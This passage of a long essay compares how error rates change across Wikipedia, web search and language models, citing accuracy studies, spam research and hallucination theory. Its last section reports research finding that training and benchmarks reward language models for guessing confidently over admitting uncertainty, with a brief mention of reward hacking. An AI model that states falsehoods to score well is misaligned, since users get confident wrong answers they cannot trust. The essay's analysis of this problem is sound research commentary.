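These results differ less than they seem to. Editors check changes as they come in, but a false claim that gets past them may remain for a long time before a reader who knows better sees it. If so, Wikipedia resembles the example with 90 short-lived and 10 long-lived errors, though with a much larger share of long-lived ones.

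Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". The two tests are the closest thing to a time series for Wikipedia's error correction. Bots and editing rules had changed a great deal in those fifteen years, but the chance that someone would quickly notice a plausible lie had not changed much. The method is crude, as Magnus admits, and it measures only quick corrections. Articles could still have become more accurate if people were adding fewer errors or if slower corrections had accumulated.

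### Later accuracy studies

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) compared German Wikipedia's coverage of 100 common drugs with two pharmacology textbooks. The comparison covered only facts that appeared in both books. Wikipedia's statements were 99.7% accurate, and it included 83.8% of the facts. English Wikipedia, tested on 50 drugs, was about as accurate and included 93.1%.

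The error rate of 0.3% can't be compared with Nature's figure of four errors per article. Nature counted critical omissions as errors, while Kräenbring and colleagues counted missing facts separately. They found 224 missing facts, 84 of which a panel of lecturers judged important for students. About 1,160 facts were present, so the error rate corresponds to three or four wrong statements. The researchers looked for errors only among facts that two textbooks agree on, which are also the ones Wikipedia's editors can most easily check. The articles were also well maintained, with an average of 263 edits by 143 editors, including bots.

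Wikipedia did worse in other tests of its drug articles. In a study by Clauson and colleagues, described by Kräenbring and colleagues, Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for the professional database Medscape. Some of the gap was deliberate, since Wikipedia's guidelines discourage detailed dosage information. In 2014 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a check of articles on 22 prescription drugs that had received new safety warnings. Editors had added 41% of the warnings within two weeks, but 36% were still missing more than a year later.

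Results also vary by subject. In 2007 the German magazine *Stern* commissioned a comparison of 50 articles from German Wikipedia and the Brockhaus encyclopedia, and Wikipedia scored higher on accuracy. A 2008 paper in *Reference Services Review* estimated the accuracy of nine Wikipedia articles on history at 80%, compared with 95–96% for other reference works. Magnus argues in *On Trusting Wikipedia* that the articles vary too much for a single verdict on all of them.

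*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to giving a recent error rate for the whole of English Wikipedia. The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy and used a language model to search for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. This is not an error rate, because a sampled fact may be true and the statement that contradicts it false. The search could also miss contradictions, and it cannot find a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

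### Has anyone repeated the 2005 measurement?

Many researchers have copied Nature's design, but apparently nobody has repeated the study with the same 42 subjects and reviewer instructions. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that larger studies of the same type suggest Wikipedia typically surpasses general encyclopedias such as Britannica over time. The Wikimedia Foundation announced one of the better-known later studies, a pilot by the consultancy Epic with Oxford University, in *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012). It covered articles in English, Spanish and Arabic. Wikipedia did well against Britannica on accuracy and references, but the researchers warned against generalising from a very small sample.

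These studies make it likely that Wikipedia has improved relative to its rivals, but they do not show how much its error rate has fallen, because the subjects, reviewers and definitions of an error differed between studies. Without a later measurement on the same scale, nobody can check even a forecast that the error rate would stay the same.

A proper comparison would be fairly easy, because Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles. The same experts could review the 2005 and current versions of each article without knowing the dates, much as Graham and colleagues had one translation system translate both old and new test texts. Dividing the number of errors by the number of statements would account for the articles having grown longer.

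### Errors that last

The tests that timed the correction of planted errors missed statements that were acceptable when added but later became unreliable. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,181 citations on English Wikipedia of scientific papers that journals had withdrawn because of errors or misconduct. Editors had added 51.5% of these citations before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

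The problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. In the formula, one citation that lasts that long adds as much to the standing total as about 14,000 false claims that each last two and a quarter hours. Shi and colleagues defined corrections strictly and did not count a warning in the reference list unless the main text also carried one. A sentence that cites a retracted paper can also still be true.

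Wikipedia editors tended to remove citations to retracted papers sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. Citations to papers widely cited by other scientists tended to last longer. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives median correction times of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. Laura Kurek, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi answered that the share is low because retractions are rare everywhere, not because Wikipedia avoids bad papers. Shi is right that the low share isn't evidence of careful editing, but it is still the relevant figure for a reader who wants to know how often a citation is bad.

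Errors last longest in articles that few people read. *Seventeen year Wikipedia hoax* (2026) describes a made-up biography of a composer called Isaacson that stayed up for 17 years. No other article linked to it, and fewer than one person a day opened it, which comes to at most about 6,200 views. By contrast, Shi and colleagues estimate that articles citing retracted papers without a warning in the text had drawn more than 250 million views by October 2024, though most of those readers probably never reached the citation. The share of articles that contain an error can therefore be very different from the share of readers who see one.

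Larger hoaxes have also lasted for years. On Chinese Wikipedia, a user called Zhemao wrote 206 fake articles about medieval Russian history between 2019 and 2022.

Wikipedia's sourcing requirement can even help an error survive. In July 2008, as a joke, someone edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and a university press book repeated the name. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014), the article then cited a 2010 newspaper story as evidence, and the name stayed until a journalist traced its origin. An editor who checked the source would have found that it supported the claim.

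On contested subjects, accuracy depends on which editors stay. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) reviews a study by Sverrir Steinsson, who graded the opening sections of articles on disputed topics, including health, politics and history, from 2001 to 2020. All nine articles summarised in the paper, including the one on homeopathy, became less accommodating to fringe views. Steinsson argues that early disputes over Wikipedia's rules went against the editors who favoured such views, and many of them left. If so, the articles improved because of a change in editors rather than faster corrections.

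The same process can have the opposite effect in a small language edition. Shi and colleagues cite work by Kharazian and colleagues, who found that a few users can gain control of such an edition and let misinformation persist. Small editions may also have no competitor to compare them with. The journalist Olavi Koistinen tested Finnish Wikipedia for the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* and found it in many ways far from flawless, but it was the only Finnish encyclopedia still being updated, since the last traditional one had closed in 2011.

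### Fewer editors per article, and machine-written text

The number of people who correct errors has not kept up with the number of articles. In 2014, according to Kräenbring and colleagues, English Wikipedia had about 40,000 editors for 4.54 million articles, or roughly 115 articles each. It still has about 40,000 active editors, but it passed 7 million articles in 2025, or about 175 each. The two counts may define an editor differently. Having more articles per editor makes it less likely that someone is watching any particular obscure article, but it does not prove that errors now last longer, because bots do some of the work and old articles on settled subjects need little attention.

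Language models could add errors faster than editors can fix them, because they make text quicker to write while checking it still takes a person's time. Suppose editors can fix 100 errors a day and 90 arrive. If machine-written text raises arrivals to 120 a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, and never levels off.

Reports listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's *'Wikipedia' directory* suggest that AI-generated errors are a real but still small problem in the English edition. Wu (2025), on volunteers who were trying to remove machine-written text, puts the number of articles that may contain such errors in the hundreds, out of 7 million. Judah (2025) describes a worse situation in obscure languages, where machine translators have made it easy to create articles full of errors. In an edition with only a few active editors, one person pasting in translations could add errors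 faster than the editors can correct them.

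## Web search: ranking against pages built to game it

Unlike vandals on Wikipedia, who seldom earn anything from the errors they add, a site owner who gets a useless page to the top of a search engine's results can earn money from its visitors. Many owners therefore study how the engine ranks pages and build pages that will rank well. As a result, the error rate of web search depends on these owners' efforts as well as on the engine's quality.

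### From crawling to ranking

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described the first version of Google in 1998. It worked in three stages, as search engines broadly still do:

1. A program called a crawler downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Google's first collection had 24 million pages.
2. The engine builds an index, much like the one at the back of a book. For each word, it records which pages contain the word, where it occurs and how large the type is.
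3. When someone enters a query, the engine looks up the words in the index, gives each matching page a score, and lists the pages in order of their scores.

The first two stages can fail, for instance when a page has disappeared since the crawler's last visit. But most of the difficulty is in choosing which ten pages to show first, because a common query matches thousands.

Apart from the generated answers that some engines now add, a search engine shows pages that other people wrote. Its errors are therefore mostly failures of relevance, where a page doesn't help with the query, or of source quality, where the page fits the query but is unreliable. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) gives an example of poor source quality. When the researchers entered the name of the site Natural News and a headline about a coming "delta lockdown", Google always put the same Natural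 News article first. The article matched the query perfectly, but it claimed that the purpose of the lockdowns was to provoke protests.

### Precision in the top ten

Precision is the share of the returned results that are relevant. Suppose someone searches for how to repair a bicycle chain, and the first ten results are six repair guides, two shops, a dead link and a page about jewellery. Precision in the top ten is 60%, so the error rate per result is 40%. For someone who wanted to buy a chain, only the two shops would be relevant, and the error rate would be 80%. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) calls the importance of a page "an inherently subjective matter", and relevance is subjective too.

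Precision in the top ten ignores both the order of the results and any relevant pages the engine missed. Recall, the share of all relevant pages that the engine finds, accounts for the missed pages. Brin and Page were willing to give up recall for precision because people look at only the first few tens of results, however many pages match.

Precision is also the wrong measure when someone wants one particular site. An engine that puts a bank's home page first has answered a search for the bank perfectly, even if the other nine results are irrelevant and precision is 10%. Researchers therefore usually score such searches by whether the right page comes first.

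### Search engines in 1997

Brin and Page wrote that some people in 1994 believed a complete index would make it easy to find anything on the web. By late 1997, the largest indexes had grown from about 110,000 pages to a claimed 100 million, and poor results were a serious problem. Only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its name. On one popular engine, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day. Another engine returned a page with only a photo and a three-word insult.

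Such pages did well because many engines mainly compared the words in the query with those on the page, so a very short page that repeated the query looked like a close match. As the web grew, so did the number of these accidental matches, while people still looked at only the first few results. The 1994 forecast had treated missing pages as the main source of errors, but adding those pages increased the errors caused by accidental matches.

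Brin and Page had a rival product to promote, and their examples are not a measured error rate. Independent comparisons had begun a few years earlier. *Multi-Service Search and Comparison Using the MetaCrawler* (1995) compares six services using data from a program that sent each query to several of them. In *Performance of Four World Wide Web (WWW) Index Services* (1996), Leighton revised a 1995 comparison that had used only eight queries, after the chief executive of Infoseek, one of the engines, complained about it.

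Leighton (1997) reports a more careful test of five engines, using ten questions from a university library's reference desk and five from another study. A program hid which engine had returned each page, because the researchers had noticed themselves forming opinions about the engines. AltaVista, Excite and Infoseek had the most relevant pages among their first twenty results, but their order depended on the definition of "relevant". Lycos returned many irrelevant pages and dead links, and HotBot often listed the same page twice. Earlier studies had disagreed about which engine was best, and none of those Leighton reviewed reported hiding the engines' names from the judges.

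Fifteen queries can reveal common kinds of failure, but they are too few for a reliable starting point for a forecast.

### What ranking by links fixed

Google's main addition was PageRank, a score based on the links between pages. A link counts as a recommendation, and it counts for more if the page that gives it has a high score itself. Brin and Page define the score of page *A* as

*PR*(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d*(*PR*(*T*<sub>1</sub>)/*C*(*T*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *PR*(*T*<sub>n</sub>)/*C*(*T*<sub>n</sub>))

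where *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>n</sub> are the pages that link to *A*, *C* is the number of links on each of those pages, and *d* is usually 0.85. A link from a page with a score of 4 and two links adds 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to the score of *A*. If that page had 100 links, it would add only 0.034. The computer starts with a guess for every page and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

Google also used the words of a link to describe the linked page. For "Bill Clinton", it returned several pages from the White House website, including one its crawler had never downloaded and knew only from links on other sites. Most of the major engines returned nothing from that site. Links helped because they were evidence from outside the page. A page's owner could write "Bill Clinton" on it any number of times but could not, at that time, easily get thousands of other sites to link to it.

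Brin and Page knew that companies manipulated search engines for profit. They thought a personalised version of PageRank could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system", but this proved far too optimistic for link ranking in general.

### How site owners learned to exploit it

In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the methods site owners were using by the mid-2000s. They define spam as any attempt to raise a page's ranking without making it more valuable. The older methods targeted scores based on words. A common score multiplies the share of a page's words that match the query by a number that is higher for rarer words. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and the rarity number is 10, the score is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Adding "apple" another 30 times raises the score to 6. Owners hid the extra words in white text on a white background.

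Owners of spam pages also posted links in blog comments and guest books, and bought expired web addresses that other sites still linked to. Some published useful material, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links, then used hidden links to pass the benefit to a spam page.

An owner could also make all the linking pages. Suppose that *n* pages link only to one target page, and the target links back to each of them. Brin and Page's formula then gives the target a score of

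(1 + *dn*)/(1 + *d*)

With 1,000 pages and *d* = 0.85, the score is 460, while the average score across the web is at most 1. The 1,000 pages need no useful content and no links from outside. Real search engines combine many signals, so a high PageRank alone did not guarantee a high position. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, building so many sites had been too expensive a few years earlier but had become very common as web addresses and hosting got cheaper. Link ranking had therefore become less reliable even though the formula had not changed.

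They also collected the few available measurements of spam. People judged 6.9% of 535 pages and 8.1% of 751 pages to be spam in two samples from 2002 and early 2003, and 18% of 748 sites in a sample from August 2003. The higher August figure does not show that spam increased, because that sample counted sites instead of pages and deliberately included many more sites with high PageRank than a random sample would. All three figures measure spam on the web, not in search results, where the amount also depends on how much an engine filters out.

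### Searches for a site and searches for information

Lewandowski (2014), in *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines*, compared Google and Bing on a much larger sample than the early studies had. The queries came from several weeks of searches in 2011 on T-Online, a German web portal. Lewandowski sorted them by popularity and divided them into ten groups with the same total number of searches. The most popular group contained 16 different queries and the least popular 643,393. Sampling from every group kept rare queries from dominating the sample.

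The study used about 1,000 queries from people looking for a known site and about 1,000 from people looking for information. An assistant checked whether the first result for each known-site query was correct. Paid volunteers, probably mostly students, judged the top ten results for the information queries. None of the judges knew which engine had returned a result.

| Type of query | What counts as an error | Google | Bing |
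| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known site | The first result is not the site | 4.7% | 23.4% |
| Information | A result in the top ten is irrelevant | 18.0% | 20.7% |

The two rows have different denominators, since the first counts queries and the second counts results. The judges of the information queries saw only the query, not what the searcher wanted to know, which Lewandowski acknowledges may have made them too generous. Only one person judged each result. When the judges graded relevance on a five-point scale instead, Bing's average over all ten results was slightly higher than Google's, so the small difference in the second row may not mean much.

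The gap for known sites is much larger and easier for users to notice. Someone who searches for a bank knows at once whether the bank's site came up, but someone who searches for information can't see the better pages the engine left out. *The retrieval effectiveness of search engines on navigational queries* (2015) makes the same point about what users can judge. Lewandowski suggests this partly explains why people preferred Google. If so, a search engine can gain a reputation for reliability from the easier task of finding known sites, and keep it while its results for the harder task of finding information get worse.

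In 1997, three of the four leading engines failed to list their own search page in the top ten. In 2011, Google put the right site first for 95.3% of known-site queries, a stricter standard than a top-ten listing. The 1997 sample is tiny, with one query for each of four engines, but known-site search had almost certainly improved a great deal by 2011. No comparable figure from the 1990s exists for information queries, so the three simple forecasts can't be tested on them.

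### Published gains that did not add up

Academic researchers usually test ranking methods on fixed collections of documents, queries and relevance judgements. Many of these collections come from TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined results published on TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. It found little evidence of progress overall, although dozens of papers had reported gains. The shorter *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues) covers 108 papers, which used 83 different versions of the test collections. The usual score was mean average precision. The score for one query is the average of the precision at the position of each relevant document. If the only two relevant documents are in first and fourth place, the precision values are 1 and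 0.5, and the score is 0.75. The final score is the average over all queries.

On most of the collections, these scores showed no upward trend over ten years. Only three papers reported better scores on the main document-search tests than the best automatic system from the original evaluations. On the 1998 collection, the freely available program Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

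All these papers could report gains because researchers compared their systems with weak ones. Suppose the best system from 1998 scores 0.30. One team raises a simple system from 0.20 to 0.22, and another raises a similar system from 0.19 to 0.22. Both teams have improved their own systems, but the best available score is still 0.30. A forecaster who compounded ten published gains of 5% would expect a total gain of 63%, when the actual gain might be zero.

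Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, found that the lack of progress was partly an artefact, because the record scores often came from systems given a long description of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only a short query. Among results for short queries, several papers beat the old records, and on two collections most of them did. But Kharazmi and colleagues confirmed that gains over a weak system are a poor guide to gains over a strong one. In their experiments, some techniques that helped weak systems made strong ones worse.

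Even the original finding is weak evidence about commercial search. Google and Bing do not take part in such tests, and they can learn from billions of clicks that academic researchers never see. Scores on one task, which involved finding the key websites on a broad subject, were also an exception and kept rising. And because the tests use a fixed collection of documents, they don't capture how site owners respond when the ranking changes.

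### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed the contest between search engines and site owners. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from two public lists of product categories and collected the top 20 results for each from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. After a first collection in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023, for a total of 6.6 million results. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time.

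Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys the product. This gives site owners a reason to publish many superficial reviews. For comparison, Bevendorff and colleagues ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their words alone and searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories, including spam and "review farms", which mass-produce shallow reviews.

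| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites that were spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites that were review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Across the collection that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35% of English-language pages had affiliate links. Bevendorff and colleagues write in their summary that a majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but they counted it in fewer than half of each engine's results.

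None of these figures is an error rate, because honest reviewers use affiliate links too and the lower rows count sites, not results. When the two researchers who sorted the sites disagreed about whether one was a magazine, a review farm or spam, they gave it the benefit of the doubt, so the true shares may be higher.

Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and number of links. The correlation is so strong because it uses averages for each position, and the number of links is a poor predictor of where any single page will rank. The top pages were also longer and more repetitive on average.

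Google's ranking changes helped temporarily. Spam sites often disappeared from the results immediately or within two weeks of a change. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped clearly after September 2022, then again in February and slightly in April. Between changes, pages with many affiliate links slowly regained their positions. Some sites began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced spam, so a site's good record did not guarantee the quality of its later pages.

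Over the whole period, affiliate spam on Google seems to have decreased somewhat. On Bing, the number of affiliate links at the 95th percentile (exceeded by only one page in twenty) fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level. But the pages on all the engines became more repetitive. Repetition was measured by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio also tends to fall when pages get longer, so the drop is weak evidence that their quality declined.

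### How much of the decline has anyone measured?

Google responded that product reviews do not represent search as a whole. A company spokesperson quoted in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) said that the study did not reflect the quality of "the billions of queries we see every day". This is a fair objection to the study's title, since Bevendorff and colleagues chose product reviews because they expected them to be vulnerable. Google also said that outside studies of other queries had found it much better than its competitors. That may be true, but it does not show that Google is as good as it used to be.

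People who complain about Google usually mean that it has got worse over many years. The study covers one year and one kind of query, and in that year affiliate spam on Google fell slightly. It has no measurements from before August 2022, so it cannot confirm or rule out that results for these queries were better in 2015.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the same queries. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* comes closest. It reports several rounds of Google searches, during which the company completed three general ranking updates and two against spam. The updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites in the results, although the averages could hide changes for particular queries. Google's warnings about low-quality results disappeared during the study, but many of the affected queries still returned low-quality sites. The researchers suspect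 that Google had dropped the warnings, in which case fewer warnings would not have meant better results.

*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compared Google, Bing and Apple on programming questions by measuring how high each engine ranked the first result from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer questions. The comparison doesn't show how results changed over time, and the study notes the lack of reliable long-term measurements.

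Such measurements are also getting harder to make. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* notes that Google stopped announcing its updates for reviews after November 2023, which makes their effects hard to trace. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company found them on 8.0% of its pages, and another put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking service. In these results, social media and forums replaced the tracked sites. A researcher who collected results before and after September could mistake the altered results for a change in what ordinary users see.

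### How errors can rise while the engine improves

Suppose site owners make 1,000 spam pages about a subject and a search engine misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. The engine then improves and misses only 5%, but the owners now make 4,000 pages. The number that get through doubles to 200, even though the engine's miss rate has halved.

Whether owners make more pages depends on what they can earn. A spam page is worth making if

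*pv* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it ranks well, *v* is what it earns if it does, and *c* is the cost of making it. If *v* is $100 and one page in 100 ranks well, a page brings in $1 on average, and making pages at 80 cents each is profitable. An engine that cuts *p* in half makes them unprofitable. If a language model then reduces the cost to 5 cents, the pages become profitable again, and they remain so even if only one in 1,000 ranks well.

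An engine's success can make spam worse, because more users mean more income from each page that ranks well. ChatNoir's low spam figures may therefore not show that its simple method resists spam better. Few people use ChatNoir, so site owners have little reason to build pages for it, and Bevendorff and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for the low figures.

Improvements to ranking can also give spammers new ways to game it. Lily Ray, a search consultant quoted by Confino, said that in 2023 Google began to rank posts by ordinary people higher to surface first-hand advice. Spammers then put their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites that the change favoured. Ray called the results the worst in her 14-year career, though she expected Google to fix the problem eventually. Her judgement is an impression rather than a measurement, but the sequence she describes is the same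 as with links in the early 2000s.

Forecasting search errors therefore requires predicting how much spam costs to make and how much it earns, as well as how the engines will progress. Past data are also harder to correct, because the method Graham and colleagues used for translation would not work well here. If someone ran Google's 2005 software on today's web, it might avoid some current spam simply because nobody builds pages to fool it any more.

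## Why language models state falsehoods and whether the rate has a floor

A search engine passes on falsehoods that other people wrote, but a language model can also state ones that nobody has written. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

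According to the paper, learning to predict text causes language models to produce false statements, and later training fails to eliminate them because most tests give more credit for guessing than for abstaining.

### How predicting text produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Models seldom get spelling and grammar wrong because both follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but a person's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is almost certain to come next, but if his birthday is not in the training text, the model can only spread its probability over many dates. Whichever date it picks is probably wrong, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

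This would happen even if the training text contained no false statements. To prove it, the paper shows that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

1. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about birthdays. Call the set of valid ones *V* and the set of false ones *E*.
2. Make up a sorting test. Half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are false statements picked at random.
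3. Use the language model to sort them. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements.
4. Compare the share of items sorted wrongly, *err*<sub>sort</sub>, with the share of false statements the model produces when it writes freely, *err*.

The result is a lower bound:

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*<sub>sort</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

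The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. A weather forecaster has a similar gap if it rains on only half the days when they forecast an 80% chance of rain.

The bound holds because each kind of sorting mistake implies false output. If the model accepts a false statement, it also produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still give the rejected group as much probability as the group has in real text. The group contains too few valid statements to take up much of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

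Suppose that texts mention 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects the 200 correct dates along with the false ones. Correct dates make up half of the test, and the model rejects a fifth of them, so *err*<sub>sort</sub> is 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, and |*V*|/|*E*| is 0.3%, so the bound is 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses for a fifth of the people and almost all of those guesses are wrong.

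### Facts that appear only once

Counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many facts a model has failed to learn, even though listing the unlearned facts is difficult. Kalai and Vempala derived the first bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

Alan Turing's estimate implies that if 20% of the birthday mentions in a large text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all. The text gives a model no information about these people's birthdays, so before any further training the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model need not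 get them wrong.

With *sr* for the share of facts that appear once and *N* for the number of training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a calibrated model with *sr* = 20%, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples, but only 7.7% with a million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate only slightly above *sr*, so with enough data the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have in this example is close to 20%.

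The proof assumes that the answers follow no pattern, that the training text is free of errors, and that people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. If the text does contain errors, the model will probably make more of them. Users who mostly ask about famous people would see fewer errors than the bound suggests, while those who mostly ask about obscure people could see more. For facts that appear many times in the text, such as the capitals of countries, *sr* is close to zero, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum error rate, and models rarely get these facts wrong.

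*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. The study trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, using 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements stayed well below the share of facts that appeared once because the models also became less calibrated, and the bound allows for miscalibration.

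Researchers trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by about 40%, because it became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced fewer doubtful ones. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. These models date from 2019 and 2020, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. But the experiment shows that the hallucination rate depends on how the developer arranges the training text, as well as on how many facts it contains.

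### Why further training leaves errors behind

The bound covers models that answer as their training text would. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has an error rate of zero without contradicting the bound. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain why in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, in notes on a lecture by Kalai. Real text rarely consists of "I don't know", so the model's miscalibration *δ* is close to 1, and the bound falls to about zero or below.

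Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, since a model that gives a group of statements too much or too little probability can improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. Later training optimizes for other things and can make the model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Later training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess.

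"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful answer but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so a version that guesses when unsure has an advantage.

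Other parts of later training can add to the problem. Developers often reward answers that people rate highly, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them. Many also train a second program to predict these ratings, and according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), optimising for high predicted ratings can favour answers that merely sound plausible. Teaching a model new facts at this stage can lower its hallucination rate at first and then raise it.

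It is uncertain how much scoring contributes to false statements. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate their effects by experiment.

### One model with two error rates

A follow-up in *Nature* comes closer to separating them. OpenAI's comparison of two small models on SimpleQA had already shown how strongly abstention affects the error rate. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran both models on the 4,326 questions, with and without an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

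| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Adding one instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's error rate, although its knowledge was the same. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, which raised the share it got right by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its answers without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

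This is also evidence against *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that a language model can only generate text, so it must guess, and better incentives can change only its style. "I don't know" is generated text too, and GPT-5-mini produced it mostly where its guesses were bad. But the experiment shows only that a model's willingness to answer can change without its knowledge changing, not that scoring caused o4-mini to guess in the first place.

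Abstaining still reduces the number of right answers. Kalai and colleagues had four larger models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Both models would therefore score lower on a test that counted only right answers.

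Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, an answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. The four models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Abstention can remove only the errors that a model rates as likely, and these models were overconfident.

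### Is hallucination inevitable?

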